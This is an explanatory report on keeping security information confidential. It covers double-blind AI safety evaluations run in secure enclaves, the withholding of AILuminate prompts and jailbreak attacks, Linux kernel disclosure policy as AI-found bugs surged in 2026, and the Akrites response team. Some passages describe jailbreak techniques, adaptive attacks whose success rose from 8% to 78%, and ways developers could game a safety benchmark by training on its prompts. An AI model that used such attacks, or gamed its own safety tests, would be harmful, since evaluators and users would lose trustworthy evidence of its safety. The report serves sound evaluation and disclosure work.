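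The developer of a commercial chatbot can nevertheless see the prompts during an ordinary test, because the model runs on the developer's servers and each prompt arrives there in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log the prompts reduce the risk, but MLCommons has to trust the company to honor them. The tester could instead run the model on its own machines. This is easy with downloadable models, but companies rarely hand over the weights of their commercial models.

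In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a way around this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed before. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

The general procedure is as follows:

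1. One party starts the enclave, and both check a signed fingerprint of the software inside.
2. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
3. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. Either may hide trade secrets, provided the hidden parts can call only functions that cannot send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

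The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff marked. AVERI is a nonprofit that develops frameworks for independent audits of AI companies and campaigns for their use. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

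*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report qualifies this claim. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to check it. Google's own services also signed and verified the software fingerprint. An enclave's privacy normally depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested. The pilot made it much harder for Google to see the prompts, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

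### Two reasons for withholding prompts

AILuminate withholds its official prompts because developers could train on them, according to Ghosh and colleagues. They don't give the other possible reason, that the prompts themselves could help someone cause harm. A developer that has seen the prompts can teach a model to refuse them without making it any safer in general. The evaluator's design is also secret, because a developer could otherwise install a copy as a filter and block exactly the answers that would lose marks. Leaked test data is a realistic concern, as Trask and colleagues cite research that found signs of it in roughly half of 31 models.

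The second reason would be fairly weak for these prompts anyway. They come from the same pool as the 1,200 public ones, so they are presumably about as dangerous. An attacker learns nothing from a question like "How do I make a bomb?" and might learn something from a model's answer, but MLCommons can publish a grade without the answers.

MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, rewrites harmful requests using known attack techniques and measures how much worse a model does. Of 39 text models, 35 received lower grades under attack. MLCommons says it withholds the attacks both to keep the test valid and "to avoid enabling malicious use". It names the families of techniques, such as role-play and encoding, which Bostrom would class as ideas, but not the exact wording, which he would class as data.

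MLCommons also removed the models' names from the draft results, so attackers can't use the results to choose the weakest model, as they could with FAR.AI's leaderboard. But MLCommons attributes the anonymity to its policy for unfinished benchmarks, and it planned to name models in version 1.0.

Developers should never see a test's prompts if the test is to stay valid, but they can't easily fix a working jailbreak without seeing it. MLCommons promised that version 1.0, planned for early 2026, would include an improved process for coordinated disclosure. Its overview of the benchmarks lists only the draft.

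### Checking a test that nobody can read

Outsiders cannot audit a hidden test, so they cannot tell whether the official prompts are realistic or favour one company, or whether the evaluator marked the answers correctly. The companies being tested are also close to the organisation that tests them. The AILuminate paper lists Peter Mattson, the founder and president of MLCommons, as affiliated with Google, and Google's models were among the first tested. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their models included.

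MLCommons responds by publishing enough for outsiders to judge the method. Anyone can read the hazard definitions, inspect ModelBench and try the 1,200 demo prompts, which MLCommons released "to provide transparency about what is under test". Fifteen volunteers checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism. The paper lists ways the benchmark could mislead people and says which remedies MLCommons had adopted. This list was an early version of BenchRisk, a method for assessing benchmarks that *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies to AILuminate. BenchRisk grew out of problems that MLCommons' developers had found in an earlier test, so it is not a fully independent check.

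The public sample is good evidence about the hidden prompts, because both come from the same pool. It is much weaker evidence about the marking of answers, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of error. The evaluator in the draft jailbreak test passed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly failed 29.7% of harmless ones, and MLCommons said these error rates made it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

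Developers can try the private evaluator through the online practice test, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing any unofficial results, even from the demo. The rule stops companies from advertising a flattering practice score, but it also makes it harder for critics to publish evidence that the marking is wrong.

A trusted outsider could inspect the hidden material without making it public. AVERI came close to doing this in the August pilot, where it handled reserve prompts and marked the answers itself. But its representatives had also worked in the MLCommons groups that wrote the hazard definitions, and its task was to assess Gemini, not the benchmark.

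### How far the benchmark reaches into weapons

About 1,000 of the official prompts concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and powerful explosives. Cybercrime falls under the nonviolent crimes category. CoSAI's charter excludes most harmful content of this kind, but MLCommons covers it with a working group that is just as easy to join. MLCommons can do so partly because it keeps the official prompts and the answers out of public repositories, a practice CoSAI's host would not allow.

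An answer fails if it enables, encourages or endorses making such a weapon. A model may describe weapons in general terms and repeat common knowledge, but it may not assemble scattered facts into a plan.

The test measures whether a chatbot refuses, not what the model knows. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would pass if it refused every prompt, while a much less capable model would fail if it encouraged an attempt. Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop the hazard categories to assess the risk of actual harm. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and a bad grade does not show that it has them.

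AILuminate also does not simulate a determined attacker. It tests models with one question at a time and leaves out expert users who adapt to a model's replies. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval refined its prompts in response to the target model and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Mattson told AIwire that the benchmark is about "near-term, practical" product safety (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024).

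Testing for dangerous capabilities would probably require more hazardous questions. An attacker could learn from an expert question about an obscure step in making a pathogen that the step matters, so the question's owner would have a reason to hide it from everyone, including the developer. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to be particularly useful for cybersecurity and government evaluations. So far the technique has worked on a small scale. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an obsolete public model, and five entries from a biology dataset. The August pilot included weapons prompts, but it tested the cheapest model in a family from 2025, which fitted on a single chip. Leading models would need large clusters of chips.

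## The private security lists of Linux

Linux is a free operating system that runs most of the world's web servers. Programmers develop its core, the kernel, on public mailing lists, where anyone can read and criticise proposed changes. For many years, however, the project has also handled some security flaws in private. Anyone who finds a flaw in the kernel can report it privately to the kernel security team. A second private list, linux-distros, warns the organisations that distribute Linux to users. Openwall, an open-source security project, runs this list, and most flaws reported there stay secret for days rather than months. In 2026, many people began finding the same flaws at around the same time with AI tools, and the kernel's developers concluded that flaws found this way should not be kept secret.

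Neither list needs a host organization's permission to keep information secret, whereas CoSAI would. The kernel security team is not a formal body and cannot sign non-disclosure agreements. Openwall writes the rules for linux-distros and debates changes to them in public.

### Two lists with different rules

A person who finds a serious kernel flaw should email the maintainers of the affected code and, in most cases, copy in the security team. Under the September 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the team's officers check the report, help with a fix and can bring in other maintainers. They prefer to release the fix as soon as it is ready, but the reporter or an affected company can ask them to wait up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, for testing and a large rollout. This countdown starts only when a fix exists, so a flaw that is hard to fix can stay secret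 for much longer.

The team releases only the fix. It keeps the report, the discussion, the reporter's identity and any exploit (a program that uses the flaw in an attack) confidential "in perpetuity" unless the reporter agrees otherwise. Outsiders can see that the code has changed, but the team does not tell them that the change fixed a security flaw.

This is awkward for distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which combine the kernel with other software and send updates to users. They need to know which of the kernel's many changes are urgent, and the linux-distros mailing list exists for that purpose. According to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, representatives of 20 distributions receive its messages, including teams at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat. A slightly larger list also includes related systems such as FreeBSD.

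To join, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. People debate applications on oss-security, a public mailing list for flaws in open-source software. Someone already on the private list, or long active on oss-security, must vouch for the distribution's representative. Members also take on tasks. Ubuntu reviews patches, Amazon watches for leaks, and Gentoo reminds reporters to publish on time.

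A reporter must tell the kernel team first, wait for a fix, and only then contact linux-distros. Reporters who post there accept a maximum embargo of 14 days, though Openwall prefers fewer than 7. When the embargo ends, the reporter must post enough detail on oss-security for distributions outside the list to fix the flaw. If the reporter gave the list an exploit that isn't essential to understanding the flaw, Openwall encourages publishing it 1 to 30 days later, roughly the time somebody else would need to write one, but allows the reporter to withhold it.

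| | Kernel security team | linux-distros |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads a report | Security officers and the maintainers of the affected code | Security contacts at 20 distributions |
| When the countdown starts | When a fix is ready | When the report arrives |
| Longest delay | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | 14 days |
| What must become public | The fix | Enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw |
| Exploits | Released only if the reporter consents | Reporter may withhold them, but Openwall encourages publication |

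Members treat reports as TLP:AMBER, with tighter limits than usual. For example, Amazon's representative may tell colleagues who are working on the fix for Amazon's distribution, but not the rest of Amazon or its customers. Members may not send customers a fix early, even without explanation, because customers could work out what it was for. A member that leaks must tell the reporter and the list immediately and investigate how it happened. Anything sent to the list may become public once the embargo ends. Openwall once intended to publish the whole archive after a delay, but says technical problems have prevented it.

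The list accepts only flaws in open-source software, so a jailbreak of a commercial AI model would not qualify. Its 14-day deadline would also suit jailbreaks poorly, because they would become public even if the developers had not found a fix.

### One flaw from report to publication

In July 2026 the security company Qualys reported RefluXFS, a flaw in one of the kernel's file systems that gave ordinary users administrator powers. The rules required Qualys to notify the kernel team first. Its advisory reached linux-distros late on 15 July, according to the list's statistics, which Openwall (2026) compiles from the email threads. Publication was first planned for "no later than July 30th" and then moved to 16:00 UTC on 22 July. The distributions therefore had almost a week to build and test updated kernels. Qualys published the advisory on oss-security 47 minutes after the planned time.

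Two months earlier, another embargo had failed within four hours. On 7 May the researcher Hyunwoo Kim told linux-distros about Dirty Frag, a flaw affecting all the major distributions, and asked for five days of secrecy. Kim had already publicly posted a patch without explaining its importance, as is normal for this part of the kernel. Someone else noticed the patch, worked out why it mattered and said so publicly. Kim then released the full details, and distributions had to rush out their updates.

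Publishing a fix without explaining it hides the vulnerability only if few people are looking. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn the clues in a public fix into a working exploit, and that projects therefore need to release fixes faster.

Between January and October 2026, linux-distros received 139 reports, compared with 93 in all of 2023. The median embargo was 6.7 days, so the list usually meets its target. But nine embargoes lasted more than 15 days. One kernel flaw due for publication on 31 March did not reach oss-security until 7 May, 50 days after the report. The longest delay, 58 days, was for a report described as "AI slop" in the eventual public posting. In a few of these cases, the flaw was already public elsewhere but nobody had posted it to oss-security.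 Openwall can penalize a late reporter only by publishing the report itself, so the limit depends on volunteers who keep track of dates.

### The dispute over deadlines and exploits

Until 2023, the kernel's documentation told people to send sensitive reports to linux-distros as well as to the kernel team. It gave the list's address but did not explain the list's rules, so some reporters took on a duty to publish without realising it.

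The two groups had already argued about deadlines in 2022. Jason Donenfeld, a kernel developer, thought the main value of linux-distros was that it forced disclosure. Because it was the usual place to send embargoed reports, he argued, nearly all of them would come under its 14-day limit, and companies could not leave them "languishing in embarrassed vendor purgatory forever". He believed the kernel team had a similar deadline of about 7 days, but another developer, Thadeu Lima de Souza Cascardo, pointed out that the 7 days applied only to releasing the fix, and that a reporter might never explain the flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, confirmed this in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel* (2022), saying the team "puts no rules or requirements" on people who send it reports.

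The disagreement was partly about what users need. The kernel team's policy protects anyone who installs every update. It does less for distributions that select individual fixes, and for researchers who want to know how often a type of mistake occurs. The same complaint returned in 2026. In April, Willy Tarreau, a veteran kernel developer, mentioned removing unneeded details from the descriptions of fixes to protect users. Yves-Alexis Perez replied in May that this also hid security fixes from the people who package software, who "definitely miss things here and there". *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026) quotes the exchange.

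The dispute came to a head in 2023 over StackRot, another kernel flaw. Solar Designer, the pseudonymous developer who runs the list, later described the private argument in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023). Two of the list's rules had annoyed the kernel team.

One difference was that linux-distros started its countdown when it received the report, while the kernel team starts when the fix is ready. If a flaw takes three weeks to fix, the kernel team can keep it secret for those three weeks and up to 7 more days. If the reporter had also told linux-distros on the first day, the flaw would have become public a week before the fix was ready. Kroah-Hartman was particularly unhappy about this.

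Under the other rule at the time, anyone who shared an exploit with linux-distros had to publish it within 7 days of disclosing the flaw. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, said only the reporter should decide. Solar Designer replied that reporters could already decide by not sending the exploit to the list, but admitted that people often failed to read the rules or changed their minds during the embargo.

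Solar Designer gave two reasons for keeping the exploit rule in some form. First, unpublished exploits make members' mailboxes attractive to attackers, and a theft might go unnoticed. Once the exploits are public, an attacker gains nothing by stealing them. Second, publication helps people outside the list, who can use an exploit to check their own version of a fix, improve tools that detect attacks, or find out whether a similar bug is dangerous. Any group that collects hazardous information, including one formed by AI developers, faces the same risk of theft, but publication can remove that risk only if the information will eventually be safe to publish.

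The kernel team changed its documentation to say that reporters should "NEVER" contact linux-distros before discussing the flaw with the kernel team. This wording remains in an older copy of the documentation. Solar Designer called the note accompanying the change "spiteful" but approved the change itself because the old arrangement had confused people.

The two sides settled most of the dispute within months. Linux-distros relaxed its rules to fit the way the kernel developers work, and Tarreau rewrote the kernel's instructions to match (*Documentation*, 2023). Today's 30-day allowance for exploits and the option to withhold them altogether both favour Torvalds's position. The 14-day limit remains, but it rarely expires too early because reporters now contact the list only after maintainers have accepted a fix.

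Processor flaws remain an exception. Fixing one may require work from chip makers and several companies with proprietary operating systems, and Solar Designer said such flaws are usually kept secret for 3 to 12 months or more. The kernel team has a separate encrypted list for them. These flaws can still be reported to Openwall's wider list shortly before a fixed publication date. Solar Designer gave the example of Zenbleed, which its finder reported to the list two days before publication.

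### What AI-assisted discovery changed in 2026

In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Tarreau recalled that the kernel security team used to receive two or three reports a week. During 2025 the number rose to about ten a week, and the increase was all "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. From the beginning of 2026 the team received five to ten reports a day. By then most were correct, and the team had to recruit more maintainers. For the first time, it also saw daily cases of two people reporting the same bug using slightly different tools.

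The number of published flaws also increased. Kroah-Hartman shared a graph of the steep rise before a September conference, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that kernel flaws were approaching a record 2,000 per release and that maintainers called themselves "completely overwhelmed".

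Other widely used projects saw similar growth. Openwall's statistics count the flaws that curl, a tool for transferring data, announced through linux-distros before each release: 4 in March, 6 in April, 18 in June, 8 in early September and 24 in October. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, disclosed 7 flaws in April, 9 in August and 14 in September. AI is the obvious explanation, but the statistics cannot prove it because they don't record how people found the flaws. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that curl and the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that pays for reports of flaws, had already closed or restricted their rewards over similar concerns.

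On 6 May 2026 Torvalds proposed that the kernel treat any security bug found by AI as public. Torvalds argued that a bug found with more or less standard tools "pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET", because others can run the same tools. Kroah-Hartman agreed "violently", and added that AI companies feed their models' output back into training or let outside firms monitor it. This second argument is weaker because, even if every company did so, exposing a flaw to some businesses and future models would reveal it far less widely than publishing it.

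Eleven days later, Torvalds complained in a routine release announcement that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). The list's secrecy was part of the problem, because people reporting bugs can't see what others have already sent, so they send it again. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes maintainers spending their time sorting duplicates and directing people to fixes that the project had merged weeks earlier.

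The documentation changed that month. Under the version in force by September, anyone who uses AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to report the same bug at once, often on the same day. The reporter writes to the public development lists, preferably with a tested fix, but should not publish the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug). Maintainers can ask for it privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar division between public and private information for jailbreaks.

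The private list is still for urgent flaws that an attacker could easily exploit against many users, and people who are unsure should still report privately. These instructions conflict with the rule on AI when a researcher uses AI to find an easily exploited flaw in millions of servers. The flaw qualifies for the private list, but under the rule on AI the researcher should report it publicly.

Other developers had reached similar conclusions. Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security in April that he was "sorely tempted" to assume others could easily find anything an AI model had found, and to stop pretending an embargo was worthwhile. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, told the list to assume a model would give a similar answer to the next person who asked a similar question. An Oracle engineer listed the makers of BIND and Unbound, two programs that look up internet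 addresses, among the maintainers who seemed to agree. But in October both projects were still giving linux-distros one or two days' notice of their flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar argument, that somebody else will publish soon anyway. The kernel team has better evidence than most people who make that argument, because it receives duplicate reports on the same day. Its case also depends on the code being open, since anyone who reads a public report of a kernel bug can write the fix. When a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, only the developer can change its safeguards.

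### A simple model of rediscovery

How much a secret is worth depends largely on how soon somebody else will find it. The following model is an illustration, not an estimate fitted to data. Suppose that other people rediscover a flaw independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per day. Over a very short period of d days, the chance that nobody finds it is about 1 − rd. Multiplying these chances over T days gives the probability that the flaw is still secret:

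P(T) = exp(−rT)

At one rediscovery per 100 days, r is 0.01, and the chance of a secret lasting through a 14-day embargo is exp(−0.14), or about 87%. At one per 10 days, the chance falls to exp(−1.4), or about 25%.

| Average rate of rediscovery | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 days | 99% | 93% | 87% | 74% | 41% |
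| One per 10 days | 90% | 50% | 25% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| One per day | 37% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If AI tools raise the rate tenfold, from the top row to the middle one, a three-month embargo becomes almost useless, but a one-day warning still usually works. Same-day duplicates suggest that some kernel bugs belong in the bottom row.

However, a low chance of survival does not by itself justify immediate publication, because the speed of public repair matters as much as the rate of rediscovery. Suppose a fix takes 14 days under embargo. If it takes as long in public, publishing at once exposes users for all 14 days. With an embargo and one rediscovery per 10 days, the flaw stays secret for an average of (1 − exp(−1.4))/0.1, or about 7.5 days, and users are exposed for the remaining 6.5. Publishing is then better only if working in public cuts the time to a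 fix below 6.5 days. That threshold falls to just under one day at one rediscovery per 100 days, and rises to 13 days at one per day.

These figures are too pessimistic about embargoes because they count every rediscovery as equal in harm to publication. Many people who rediscover a flaw are researchers who will report it, while a public posting reaches every attacker. They are also based on a constant rate of rediscovery, but many people probably try a new AI model on the same code in the week it comes out, so rediscoveries come in bursts.

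Openwall's statistics show that at least five of the 139 embargoes in 2026 ended early, including Dirty Frag's. The 139 embargoes lasted about 1,200 days in total, so roughly one ended early per 240 days of embargo, a far lower rate than the same-day duplicates would suggest. But the figure counts only breaches that somebody noticed, and an attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep quiet. Reporters also tend to contact linux-distros late, when a fix is ready and little time remains for anyone else to find the flaw.

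### The case for embargoes

Joshua Peisach, a developer who replied to Torvalds's proposal, objected that its logic implied no bug in open-source code had ever been secret, since anyone could in principle find one by reading the code, with or without AI. AI makes a bug easier to notice, but a person still has to look in the right place. A public report brings the bug to many more people, including those who would never have looked. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a codebase contains only a finite number of bugs. But kernel developers constantly add new code, so the bugs may not run out.

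ROI AI disputed the evidence about duplicates. It had reported about a dozen flaws to one large, unnamed project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence against the kernel team's daily experience, and the company, which posted from its sales address, appears to have a commercial interest in AI-found flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, ROI AI (2026) also argued that publication helps attackers and puts maintainers under time pressure. The point about time pressure doesn't depend on the company's dozen reports or its commercial interest.

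GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop environment for Linux, shared this concern for volunteers, calling the kernel's policy "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who might feel they had to fix a flaw urgently. But it too decided that its old limit of 90 days for keeping reports confidential was too long, and cut it to 30 days from August 2026. People who don't regularly maintain a GNOME program sometimes try to fix a flaw once it has a public identification number, so the long wait only delayed their help. GNOME said a shorter limit would probably have worked better even without the increase in AI-generated reports.

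Kernel developers have also objected that private lists leak. In an online exchange with Kroah-Hartman and others, a security specialist writing as zmanion proposed giving linux-distros a week's notice of any flaw with a clear effect on security, arguing that a leak would be no worse than never having warned the distributions. This is a strong reply with regard to attackers, and the model supports it, because even a short-lived secret gives defenders some time. But it does not address the maintainers' workload, since somebody still has to read each private report, check it against others that nobody else can see, and answer its sender.

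The kernel's rule has not ended embargoes, even for kernel flaws. Between June and October 2026, linux-distros received ten embargoed reports of them, several with a requested embargo of five days. Openwall does not record which reports involved AI. The Linux Foundation has responded to the flood of reports with a new confidential team called Akrites.

### The October 2026 disclosures

On 20 and 21 October 2026, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) sent six reports of unfixed flaws to maintainers and to public mailing lists at the same time. ZDI, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, collects flaws and normally reports them to software makers in private. Five of the six reports concerned the kernel and one concerned a program that manages network connections, according to *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026).

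ZDI rated two of the flaws 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Both affected KSMBD, a file-sharing server built into the kernel, and an attacker could trigger one over a network without logging in. A third flaw had a lower score but was more urgent, because a working exploit for it was public. The flaw let an ordinary user take full control of a computer through a part of the code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed. One Linux support company got the exploit to work on several versions of Debian, Ubuntu and AlmaLinux.

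Distributions had no time to prepare. By 23 October, AlmaLinux was testing fixed kernels but had not released them to ordinary users. The security company Sysdig knew of no attacks when it published its analysis on 24 October, though three days is a short time to detect any.

It is unclear whether ZDI meant to publish the reports. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026), citing the news site Phoronix, treated the postings as a mistake. The Hacker News' *Two CVSS 9.0 Linux KSMBD RCE Flaws Disclosed on Public Mailing Lists* (2026) noted that the reports credited TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI scanner, and said ZDI appeared to be following the kernel's rule on bugs found by AI. ZDI copied in both the private security address and the public lists, which fits either explanation.

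Kroah-Hartman's replies suggest that the rule had not settled the matter even among its supporters. A flaw found by an AI scanner was supposed to go to public lists, yet he wrote about one report, "For some reason you sent this to public lists," and complained that it came without a patch. In another reply, he told ZDI to fix its submission process. His complaint about missing patches is the stronger one, because the argument for publicity depends on quick repair, and ZDI had given attackers and maintainers the same information while leaving the maintainers to do all the repair work.

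The kernel's developers revised the reporting guide again for Linux 7.4. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists new instructions for first-time reports, follow-ups and fixes for AI-found bugs. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reported on 1 December that AI-found bugs still go through the public process with no embargo.

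## Akrites, a confidential vulnerability team at the Linux Foundation

Akrites is a shared security team that collects reports of unfixed flaws in open-source software, keeps them confidential, and works with the software's maintainers on a fix. The Linux Foundation launched it on 25 June 2026 with 19 founding members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). Those seven also belong to CoSAI, where OASIS Open's rules would put the same reports in a permanent public archive.

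Akrites is therefore the clearest evidence that an open-source host can take on confidential work if it wants to. It is weaker evidence that the work goes well, because there is little public information about what the team has handled since September 2026, when it planned to open its reporting platform.

### The models that prompted it

In spring 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The Linux Foundation is one of Glasswing's launch partners, along with companies that later helped found Akrites, such as Cisco, Google and JPMorganChase.

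OpenAI followed with Trusted Access for Cyber. *Security and Vendor response*, which Saini wrote for the British open-technology group OpenUK, describes three levels of access. Anyone could use the standard GPT-5.5, and verified defenders could use it with Trusted Access. OpenAI reserved a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved work such as checking whether an exploit works. OpenAI decides who qualifies based on the applicant's identity, purpose and competence.

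These programmes limited who could use the models but left users to work out what to do with the results. Anthropic estimated that its tools had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Banks told the security company Chainguard that they were finding flaws they were not equipped to fix (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). A bank that finds a flaw in a widely used library rarely employs the library's maintainers, and other companies may be scanning the same code.

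Christopher Robinson is chief technology officer of both OpenSSF and Akrites. In the TFiR interview *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, Robinson recalled that OpenSSF's community had proposed an incident response team four or five years earlier, but the problem had not seemed pressing enough until Glasswing and OpenAI's programme made it so. Robinson's worst case was that companies would run a scanner and file thousands of reports without helping maintainers act on them.

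In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to build a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and American critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are due to take part, along with private companies. Robinson said Akrites was in talks with the US government about Gold Eagle and had spoken to European and Japanese officials.

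### Who belongs, and what they contribute

Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites has Associate, General and Premier members, with different fees and benefits for each tier. The founders did not describe the benefits in the launch announcement. Every member must also lend the project between one and ten engineers. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, is providing the initial funding.

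Robinson wants a core team of incident responders supported by the members' experts, some of whom already know the maintainers of important projects. The team is eventually supposed to work around the clock from several countries.

The Linux Foundation set up Akrites alongside OpenSSF, which still produces guidance, training and standards, mostly in public. Akrites handles individual flaws and will pass general lessons back to OpenSSF to turn into white papers or courses. Confidential repair is not new to the foundation. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to arrange for private patch development and create an embargo list. With Akrites, the foundation does this work itself, for projects it might not host.

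### A report's route through Akrites

If a bank uses an AI model to scan an image-decoding library and discovers that a malformed image lets an attacker take over a server, it can send the details to Akrites. Robinson's team is basing its platform on VINCE, CERT/CC's 2020 system for managing vulnerability cases, and is adding language models that spot duplicates and draft patches. Robinson intends to release the finished platform as open source, which would let anyone inspect the software or run a copy without seeing the reports stored in Akrites's own copy. OASIS's STIX and TAXII similarly separate public tools from private contents.

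The response team checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone else has already reported it. By August, two months after the launch, Robinson had received thousands of reports and estimated that about 30% were duplicates.

For this analysis, Robinson prefers open-weight models, such as China's Kimi, partly because the team can use them without disclosing confidential findings to a shared commercial service. Kroah-Hartman had a similar worry about AI companies. Robinson accepted that the leading commercial models are better at combining several flaws into one attack.

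Francis Perron, who directs the response team, described the next stage in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, an oss-security discussion that had moved from GNOME to Akrites. Perron (2026) wrote that, by default, the team will validate a finding and have a patch ready "before any disclosure". Perron also promised to involve maintainers early in developing fixes and to use the reporting channels that larger projects already have. It is not obvious how the team can both prepare a patch before disclosure and involve maintainers early, since a maintainer of the image library might first hear of the flaw when the finished patch arrives. Perron said there would be exceptions for projects that work differently.

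Some maintainers may not want the patch. GNOME's security team has stopped forwarding vulnerability reports to projects that ban AI-generated content, because most reports now contain some. Those projects would presumably also object to a patch drafted by a language model.

The last stage is publication. If Debian and Ubuntu ship the image library, they need time to build and test their updates. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, explained in the same discussion that the private linux-distros list is involved only at this point, after a project has confirmed and fixed a flaw. Coopersmith hoped Akrites would use the list rather than create a rival, and Perron replied that the team was already looking into it. If Akrites sends the report there, the list's 14-day limit will apply. But much open-source software is not part of any Linux distribution, so Akrites may need another way to warn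 the people who use it.

OpenSSF also runs Siren, a list it started in 2024 to share intelligence about threats to open-source software after publication, such as the addresses attackers use and the signs that they have broken in. Siren accepts only TLP:CLEAR material, and anyone can read it. It would be a good place to report that criminals had begun exploiting the image flaw after its release, but posting the bank's original finding there would tell criminals about the flaw before anyone had fixed it.

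### How long the flaw stays secret

The Akrites founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, calls confidentiality "non-negotiable" and an undisclosed flaw in widely used software "in effect, a weapon". Neither the letter nor the launch announcement sets a maximum embargo or names anyone who can extend one. Eclipse, by contrast, has a three-month target.

The launch announcement lists the Traffic Light Protocol among the standards that Akrites will follow, but does not give a default label. An engineer on loan from a bank, for example, could warn colleagues there under TLP:AMBER but not under TLP:RED.

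In practice, the affected project may often set the deadline. If Akrites follows each project's existing process, GNOME's 30-day limit will apply to flaws in GNOME. Under the Linux kernel's rule on AI-found bugs, Akrites would have nothing to embargo, though it could still help write the patch.

When a maintainer does not answer, the finder's own policy may matter more. Anthropic, a founder of Akrites, aims to pass a flaw to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not respond within 15 days, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. It then publishes when its usual deadline expires. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, its target is 7 days. Akrites is an obvious candidate for that role, but if it wanted a longer embargo than Anthropic allowed, the two would have to agree on which deadline applied.

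The number of people who know about a flaw also affects how long it stays secret. As the founders wrote in the letter, every additional party that holds an unfixed vulnerability makes a leak more likely. Their own arrangement adds people. Nineteen founders lending one to ten engineers each would provide between 19 and 190. As an illustration, suppose each person who sees a report has an independent probability p of leaking it during the embargo. The probability of at least one leak among n people is

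1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, the risk is about 2% for 19 people and 17% for 190. Akrites can keep the risk near the lower figure by showing each case only to the few engineers working on it. Removing duplicates helps mainly by getting the flaw fixed sooner. It does not reduce the number of people who know about the flaw, because those who found it independently still know.

A central store of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target, as Solar Designer warned about the mailboxes of linux-distros members. In August, Robinson was bringing in experts from member companies to audit the platform and try to break into it. The team planned to test it next with real and invented reports, then open it in September. InfoQ's *Getting CRA Compliant Hardens the Code*, a podcast from November, introduced Robinson as chief technology officer of Akrites, so the project was still under way. That does not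 establish that the platform had opened or that any flaw had gone from intake to a published fix.

### Whether secrecy still works

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubted the whole approach. Like Torvalds, he thought that flaws found by language models are not secret, and he added that embargoes may only delay fixes.

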